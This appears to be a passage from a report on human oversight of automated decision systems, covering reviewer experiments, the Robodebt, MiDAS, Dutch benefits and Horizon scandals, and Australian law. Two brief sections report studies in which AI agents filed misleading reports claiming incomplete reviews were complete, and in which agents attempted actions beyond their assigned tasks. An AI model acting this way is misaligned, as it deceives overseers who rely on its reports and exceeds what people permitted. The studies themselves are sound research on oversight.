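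When teachers were shown a mark that was too harsh and told it came from a colleague, their own marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the correct one. When a harsh mark was labelled as coming from an AI, the gap was 22 per cent larger after statistical adjustment. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers seem to have trusted a strict AI more than a generous one, which would leave a pupil who deserved an 8 with too low a mark.

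The label had a modest effect, about 0.3 points out of 10. More troubling, the teachers left much of the error in place under either label, even though working out the correct mark took only simple arithmetic.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which doctors did worse as their software deteriorated. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 38 per cent of whom were medical students in their final year, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They described the AI as 96 per cent accurate, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound also didn't match the recording.

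The doctors' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, and in the last they corrected more than half of its errors. But from the second block on, they would have done better without the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 37.5 per cent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. A doctor can reject several wrong outputs without realising that the system has broken down, and then nobody reports the fault.

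Software's recommendations can also change the kinds of errors reviewers make while their overall accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some received recommendations, 70 per cent of them correct, that the researchers had prepared with the language model GPT-4. They needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people without AI did, and less still when the recommendations came with an explanation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

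If the same thing happened in fraud detection, investigators with AI might catch more fraudsters but accuse more innocent people, and their accuracy rate wouldn't show it. Benk and Miller report that expertise did not prevent this, but their participants were members of the public, and "expertise" meant knowledge relevant to word puzzles. The result may not apply to trained investigators.

### Supervising agents

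An AI agent's overseer has more to check, because the agent produces a result through many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

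Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would therefore learn little by asking staff whether they have checked the agent's work.

The advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and the beginners 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove slower checking works, because repairing a defect also takes time. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measures oversight by counting clicks could therefore reward people who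 fix fewer defects.

Many professionals also rely on passing checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is sensible when the tests are good, but silent defects are by definition the ones tests don't cover.

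An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work, because a manager who reads only the report may not learn that work is missing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either described the review as complete or didn't disclose the gap.

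People also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on an AI reviewer. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

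The rules gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when the agent asked.

There were 140 rules at four per person, so this group had 35 people. Together they faced 245 excessive actions and blocked about 40 per cent of them. Compared with this group, the group that approved each action blocked about 20 percentage points more, and the AI reviewer about 15 points more. Even the best arrangement therefore let through roughly two in five. Users may have approved some of these actions deliberately, because they liked them despite not having requested them, but this would still be a problem for a company that relies on approval to keep an agent within its task.

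### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that oversight can work comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them software that condensed hundreds of pieces of data about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

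The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong values into the model, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff decisions matched the risk scores more closely after the software arrived, but the staff didn't follow the scores blindly. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases it flagged as highest-risk, and 57 per cent of those it had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the others.

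Many of these families did need help. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores of 11 to 15 should have been higher, but to only 15 per cent of the other families in that range. This evidence is important because the recalculated score is only another prediction and could be wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff heard the calls and could look up the family's records themselves, so they still had the correct information when the model didn't. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff may never get that practice, the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

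Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged cases, though they may have had other reasons to. They also appear to have corrected individual scores without discovering the fault that produced them, much as the doctors rejected wrong outputs without noticing that the AI was failing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the software had shown them its inputs, but might also have trusted the inputs and stopped looking at the records.

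### What helps a reviewer

Independent information probably explains much of the difference between the hotline staff and the doctors. The hotline staff had a phone call and a database that the software didn't control. The doctors had a recording, a picture of the same recording and a few facts about the patient. A doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient or order another test, which would give them a reason to disagree with the AI.

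A popular remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the software's answer, so that the answer doesn't shape their first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such measures reduced overreliance on AI, although people disliked the ones that worked best.

Schlicker and colleagues had half of their doctors write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and it didn't help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, these doctors were right 52 per cent of the time after seeing its answer, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw its answer first. Their unaided first judgements had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but every doctor who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. The doctors' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because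 they believed it was 96 per cent accurate.

Software can also help people explore the evidence without recommending an answer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who used such software kept thresholds close to those of people without AI. But they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate overall.

Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the last three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Everybody received the feedback, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. Participants remained about as confident when they were wrong. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for feedback too, because they rarely learn whether a decision supported by AI was right.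 A lender, for example, can find out which borrowers defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

In the simulated medical task of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts who were warned about possible AI errors were less likely to adopt the AI's bias, but they still made more errors than people who worked without AI. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about a law that relies on making overseers aware of automation bias.

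Training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects, according to Sterz and colleagues. Confidence scores may even reduce the effort people put into checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people worked less hard when the AI was confident. This saves time if the scores are reliable, but it also means people check the AI's confident errors least. The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated their own judgement.

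### When errors are rare

Better software leaves fewer errors to find, which makes review harder to justify. The table shows what happens if the reviewer in the invoice example keeps her 80 per cent hit rate and 10 per cent false-alarm rate as the software improves.

| Share of 10,000 outputs that are wrong | Errors before review | She fixes | She creates | Errors after review | False-alarm rate she must stay below |
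|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 1,020 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 998 | 1,002 | 0.16% |

With the best software, only 16 of the reviewer's 1,014 objections are right. If she receives feedback, she will learn that objecting is nearly always a mistake and raise her threshold for objecting. That is the correct response if all errors are equally bad, but she will then miss more of the 20 bad invoices.

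People also learn to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, so they miss more. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* may have relaxed even faster. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, visible failures seem to make people alert for a short time, and good software produces few of them.

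Most experiments include far more errors than a reviewer would meet at work. Every mark that the Greek teachers saw was wrong, and so were half of the AI's answers to the doctors. Researchers do this because a participant who judged 40 cases would probably see no errors if only one output in 500 were wrong. But these experiments may therefore overestimate how well people watch reliable software over many months.

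Laboratory studies may also underestimate how well reviewers catch errors. Participants in an online study can't phone a supplier or ask a colleague, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. The developers they interviewed also set limits for agents beforehand, planned the work with them and watched them as they ran. Laboratory scores wouldn't count the errors a developer prevents by, for example, keeping an agent out of the live database.

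Experiments also tend to end before boredom becomes a serious problem. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A real overseer might do the same job every week for years. If the software makes one error in 500 cases, someone who reviews 100 cases a day would encounter about one error a week, and usually wouldn't find out if she missed it. Unless the organisation plants known errors among the real cases, neither she nor her manager can easily tell a week without errors from a week in which she missed one.

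## What happened when public bodies and state companies handed decisions to software?

In the best-documented public scandals, people noticed that the software was wrong, which reviewers in experiments often fail to do, but the organisation carried on anyway, sometimes for years. Inquiries, auditors and courts have examined four such cases in detail: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon.

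### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefits have to report their earnings every fortnight, because those earnings determine that fortnight's payment. The welfare department compared these reports with the annual income figures that employers gave the tax office. When the two differed, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Officers handled about 20,000 such cases a year.

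In 2015 the government automated this work. The software spread a person's income from the tax records evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported, as the federal judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefit. Her income averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. If her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, the software uses that average to calculate that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight and owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but people who claim unemployment benefit have often moved in and out of work.

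An officer no longer made inquiries to check the discrepancy. Instead, the department asked the woman to explain it, and if she didn't, it treated the calculated amount as a debt. It could take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. In effect she had to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from an employer that no longer existed. The scheme covered supposed overpayments as far back as the financial year 2010–11, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

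In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out that the law required officials to consider a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which wanted the scheme, told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, about the advice that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging, and stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found this proposal misleading. The Commission also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison rejects the Commission's criticism of him.

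Senior people in government had little reason to question the scheme, because the package that included it was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years and Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

Later checks also failed to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that it continued even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries. A tribunal ruling could cancel one person's debt but did not change the software. The scheme ran until November 2019, although the Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the start of 2017, when its faults had become apparent.

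By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Beach also notes many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that in 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. A first settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been recklessly indifferent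 to whether it was.

That claim led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm, or apply for a larger sum based on their losses. The last payments should arrive by July 2028.

The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That figure is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so much of it is probably money that nobody owed, but the promised savings never existed either.

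### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with averages, and it also accused claimants of fraud. Its staff had previously judged whether an overpaid claimant had meant to cheat. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could make that judgement without them.

Employers report wages by the quarter. If a woman earns $6,000 in April and then loses her job, her wages average about $460 a week over the quarter, including the weeks for which she claimed benefits. An official could clear this up quickly by phoning her employer. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that MiDAS instead sent a questionnaire to their online accounts and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Many people had stopped checking those accounts when their benefits ended.

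So no person judged whether someone had intended to deceive the state. A gap between two records can show that somebody received too much money, but not that she lied to get it. Michigan could take up to four times the disputed amount from wages or tax refunds. People had 30 days to contest a finding, but the state's auditor found that many had never received a notice (Michigan Public, 2016).

The agency's managers could have stopped MiDAS, and the results of appeals gave them a reason to. The same auditor found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. But few people appealed. The agency's figures suggest that appeals resolved about 7 per cent of the fraud cases from this period, so managers could assume that the other 93 per cent were sound. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that also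 point to a data-import fault that meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

Steve Gray, who exposed MiDAS's flaws as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, also blamed policy. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40 to 27 per cent by 2019, and he told Bridge Michigan that the decline was "baked into the system". But the state had restricted eligibility by law two years before it adopted MiDAS, so the software can't have caused the whole decline.

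The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 per cent error rate, comes from a partial review. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in under two years. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller review in August 2017 covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases with and without an investigator.

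| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators may have made the findings more accurate, or the agency may have sent them the cases where fraud was more likely. Either way, 44 per cent is a terrible rate for accusations that a person had supposedly examined. Adding an investigator to every case would probably not have been enough.

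The review also found that in most of the reversed cases, contrary to the common impression, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to, though she hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was much worse at identifying fraud than at identifying overpayments.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its MiDAS software decide fraud cases alone in 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding over $20.8 million. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that an interim review found refunds were owed in only 13 per cent of reversed cases. In the others, the agency had often never collected the penalty. These reviews covered fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer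 later disclosed that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims from the six years before its launch. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials kept checking the cases that software selected, but the results were still disastrous. Since 2005, the Dutch tax authority had paid parents childcare benefit in advance and settled the amount later. Officials decided which applications to examine more closely.

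From 2013 a statistical model took over much of that selection. Trained on past applications, it estimated the risk that a new one contained errors and sent the highest-scoring applications to an official. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The official who received a case didn't learn why it had scored highly, and so had little to go on beyond the fact that it had been flagged.

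The most damaging gap came after the selection, when no official asked whether the repayments were proportionate. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own contribution to the childcare, she had to repay the full €10,000. If the authority also decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it refused her an ordinary payment plan.

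Much of the harm did not involve the model. After a 2013 press scandal about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, a team of officials began to investigate whole childcare agencies. The team stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without evidence against the individual families.

Several institutions could have ended this. In 2017 the authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but managers set her memo aside. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation the same year. Parliament had written a harsh law, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of it until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative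 courts had all played a part.

According to early estimates, about 26,000 parents were affected, and the state has since recognised more. Many faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. That December, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

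### Horizon

The British Post Office is a state-owned company, and most of its branches belong to sub-postmasters, who run them as self-employed agents. They used to do their accounts on paper or with simple programs such as Capture, which ran on a single computer. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, a networked accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm.

Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If the branch had less, the sub-postmaster's contract generally required her to make up the difference. Software errors caused some of these shortfalls. In 2015, for example, Horizon recorded one transfer of £8,000 to a Scottish branch four times, which produced an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

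A sub-postmaster with paper accounts could check them for mistakes. With Horizon, she could see only part of the data, and Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without her knowledge.

At about the same time, the courts lost a check on computer evidence. Section 69 of a 1984 act had required anyone who relied on such evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, as Baroness Chakrabarti recounts in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts then presumed that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence that could have rebutted this presumption.

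The old rule might not have saved the sub-postmasters, since Fujitsu could have certified that Horizon was working. But someone would have had to sign that statement, and the defence could have questioned them.

The Post Office was best placed to stop the prosecutions because it brought most of them. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, which violates the segregation of duties that accountants would demand even for a payment of €4,000. In 2013 its barrister Simon Clarke advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting but didn't tell the people it had already convicted. It later spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself, according to Lord Beamish in a March 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament.

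Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. It also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty. Some sub-postmasters had only small sums to repay, while others went to prison, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

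A group of sub-postmasters had to go to court to prove that Horizon was unreliable. The High Court ruled in their favour in December 2019, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and a 2024 act of parliament cancelled most of the rest at once. Payments to 9,100 people had passed £1.2 billion by the time Railton, the Post Office's chair, responded to the inquiry's first volume in *We apologise unreservedly*.

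Other parts of the remedy have moved slowly. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), the inquiry told participants in mid-2026 that the rest of its report was highly unlikely to appear before September, and the police were waiting for the report before recommending any charges. The Post Office was also opposing the first appeal against a conviction that relied on Capture.

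The presumption that computers work properly has proved hard to remove. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the amendment, hoping the government would offer something better. When peers returned to the subject in March, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to change court rules instead. Citing a letter from her, he added that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols and France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, yet criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt", according to Westminster Brief.

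Nearly every prosecution now uses some computer evidence, such as phone records, and the government's difficulty is that proving each system reliable could be slow and expensive. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) listed rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting evidence from computers. Such rules might lead to more questions about computer evidence, but they would leave the presumption in place.

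### What came from the software

The four systems had different faults, and people made different decisions about how to use them.

| Case | Type of software | Fault in the software | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | Little, since it averaged incomes as instructed | To use averages without legal authority, and make recipients disprove the debt |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | It lacked some of the data it needed | To treat a discrepancy as fraud and impose heavy penalties |
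| Dutch benefits | Statistical model | It scored people as riskier if they weren't Dutch | To include nationality, and reclaim everything after a small mistake |
| Horizon | Accounting software | It showed shortfalls that didn't exist | To treat its figures as proof, and withhold evidence of bugs |

Imagining each case with flawless software helps separate the causes. Only Horizon would have been very different, since most of its victims would have had no shortfall to explain. Robodebt would have been just as unlawful, because a perfect program would have calculated the same averages. In Michigan, flawless data would have spared some people, but no wage record could have shown what they intended. A fair Dutch model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it picked would still have lost everything over a small error.

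Most of the injustice in all four cases would have disappeared if people had behaved better, even with the same software. A Robodebt letter could have politely asked a question, and an officer could have followed it up. An apparent shortfall in Horizon could have led to a search for the bug. The Dutch model, however, would still have singled out foreigners for extra checks.

The software still contributed to the harm, because it let agencies accuse people with little effort. At the officers' old pace of 20,000 cases a year, Australia would have needed more than 21 years to pursue 433,000 people, and somebody would probably have stopped it well before then. Robodebt and MiDAS were also what Bovens and Zouridis call system-level bureaucracies, in which no caseworker meets the citizen and learns, for example, that she only worked until April. Courts gave Horizon's figures more weight than they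 would have given a rival shopkeeper's notebook, which helped to shift the blame onto the people running the branches.

Lack of knowledge explains less of these failures than one might expect. Australian government lawyers, Palmen and Clarke all identified serious problems and put them in writing, but none of them could switch anything off. The people who could do so expected savings, feared looking soft on fraud or had an organisation's reputation to protect. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for human oversight, the lawyers had enough epistemic access but no causal power, while their superiors had the power but lacked fitting intentions. Training people to spot computer errors would have done little to solve either problem.

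### Why AI is the wrong thing to blame

Only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from data, although commentators often cite all of these scandals as warnings about AI. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and Horizon was accounting software of a kind that businesses had used for decades.

A law that covers only AI could miss a system like Robodebt. The EU's AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a program that averages income, as Robodebt's did, would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader because it applies to solely automated decisions, whatever technology produces them.

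The cases also show the limits of making software easier to understand. Lawyers understood income averaging before Robodebt began, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. Explanations help only if someone who can act on them is willing to, or if the victims can take them to a court that will consider them.

These cases offer little reassurance about AI. A person who received a Robodebt letter could disprove it with a few payslips and a calculator. If a model had calculated the debt from hundreds of details about her life, she might never have found the mistake, and the government's lawyers might have missed it too. AI can also be used for judgements that fixed rules handle badly, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive, so agencies may be tempted to automate more of them.

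### An automated system that passed its audits

A large fraud detection system in the United States has a much better record. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, used to pay most claims before checking them for fraud. In 2011 it introduced the Fraud Prevention System, which analyses claims before payment and flags doctors and suppliers whose billing looks suspicious.

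The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the Fraud Prevention System used by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017). Investigators told the GAO that the system helped them find and prioritise suspects faster. It also automatically refused nearly 324,000 claims that broke specific payment rules in the 2016 financial year, which saved about $20.4 million.

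Those refusals averaged only $63 each, and they affected businesses with billing departments. Refusing a claim did not establish fraud. For that, investigators still had to interview patients and visit offices, for example, and the GAO found that the system had not made this part of the work much faster. In Michigan, by contrast, a computer flag could become a finding of fraud, and an unemployed person could owe several times the disputed sum.

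Congress also required the health department's inspector general to certify Medicare's savings from the system in its first three years, so officials couldn't count every suspicious payment as money saved. For the third year, Medicare reported $454 million in savings, but the inspector general certified only $133 million. That was still $2.84 for each dollar spent, enough to justify the system's cost.

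The audits mostly measured money and speed, so they are weaker evidence that the system was fair. A thorough evaluation would also record how many honest doctors the system wrongly led investigators to suspect, and how long each doctor took to clear their name.

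## Who answers for what the software decides?

Even when an inspector general can certify how much a fraud detection system saves, somebody still has to answer to an honest doctor it flags. A company's board can name that person, but a public agency must first ask whether its officials may let software decide at all. Australians have argued about this at length, partly because of Robodebt.

### Powers that belong to an official

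A law usually gives a power to the holder of a particular office. Australia's Commissioner of Taxation, for example, can cancel interest on a late tax bill. No commissioner could decide every request personally, so the law also allows delegation to deputies, and authorised staff act in the deputies' names. An official who delegates the power to anyone else acts unlawfully, and a court can set aside the resulting decision. Permission to delegate to officers doesn't cover a computer program.

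Australian agencies need "express legislative authority" before a system makes a decision under legislation, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts the country's federal laws. The note doesn't extend this requirement to software that only recommends a decision or summarises the evidence. An agency may be able to avoid the requirement by having an official confirm each output, as with Article 22 of the GDPR.

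Under a separate rule, an official who has discretion, meaning a choice between several lawful outcomes, must be willing to consider exceptions to a policy. The tax office may have a policy of refusing to cancel interest for people who filed late, but an officer must still be willing to listen to a woman who filed late because she was in hospital. An officer who never makes exceptions "fetters" the discretion, which is unlawful. Software that refuses every late filer fetters it in every case. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that an Australian parliamentary committee raised this concern about automation in those two areas.

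Some decisions involve no discretion for software to restrict. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a benefit for anyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A computer can look up the name as lawfully as a clerk can, and probably with fewer mistakes. By contrast, OPC says that deciding whether somebody is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts" needs judgement. A programmer could turn "reasonable efforts" into "four job applications a month", but that would replace the test that Parliament chose.

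A language model might take the woman's hospital stay into account, but that wouldn't answer the objection about delegation, because Parliament still gave the power to somebody else.

### Treating the program's decision as the minister's

Parliament can remove the delegation problem by authorising the software. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which LSJ's *Computer says no* dates to 2001, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under migration law. The Department of Immigration and Citizenship's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) notes that the programs must operate "under the Minister's control". The law treats a program's decision as the minister's own.

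A minister may therefore have legally decided thousands of visa applications without seeing any of them. Ministers have long answered for decisions by staff they never met, but they can ask an official for the reasons and can't necessarily get them from a program. The word "control" also doesn't specify how much the minister has to know about the software.

The fiction does give an applicant somebody to take to court. OPC now expects new laws on automated decisions to nominate, by position, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility. But its list of suitable nominees includes an agency with its own legal personality, which isn't a natural person.

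Australia's Home Affairs department says that automated processes can grant a visa but that an officer always makes the decision to refuse one (The Koala News, *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*). This limits the risk to applicants, who are unlikely to complain about a mistaken grant, although such a mistake may harm the public.

By 2024 Parliament had passed 46 provisions that let computers make decisions. Brennan and colleagues complain that it added them ad hoc, often without any safeguards. A system's legal authority can also lapse when the law changes. They cite a 2025 finding by the Commonwealth Ombudsman that a department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. The title of the Ombudsman's report attributes the error to a system that stayed the same after the law changed.

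### The letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a computer-generated letter that no official had read before it went out. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel all the interest. A tax officer discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced the letter.

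In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and said this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. That left about A$318,000 of the original account unpaid. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

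Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't use it again. All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that his payment would settle the whole account. Two of them still ruled against him because they held that a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind as well as express it outwardly. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had meant to collect the tax first and consider the interest later, and he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

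The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the usual link between decisions and human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates one letter, receives a different one from the typist, and signs it without reading it. An agency shouldn't be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer was privately thinking.

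Kerr has the better argument about fairness. The tax office chose the template and employed the officer, while Pintarich and his bank had no way of knowing that anything had gone wrong. The majority accepted that there might be some unfairness but thought such cases would probably be rare. Kerr doubted this, given how much agencies already combined human and automated work.

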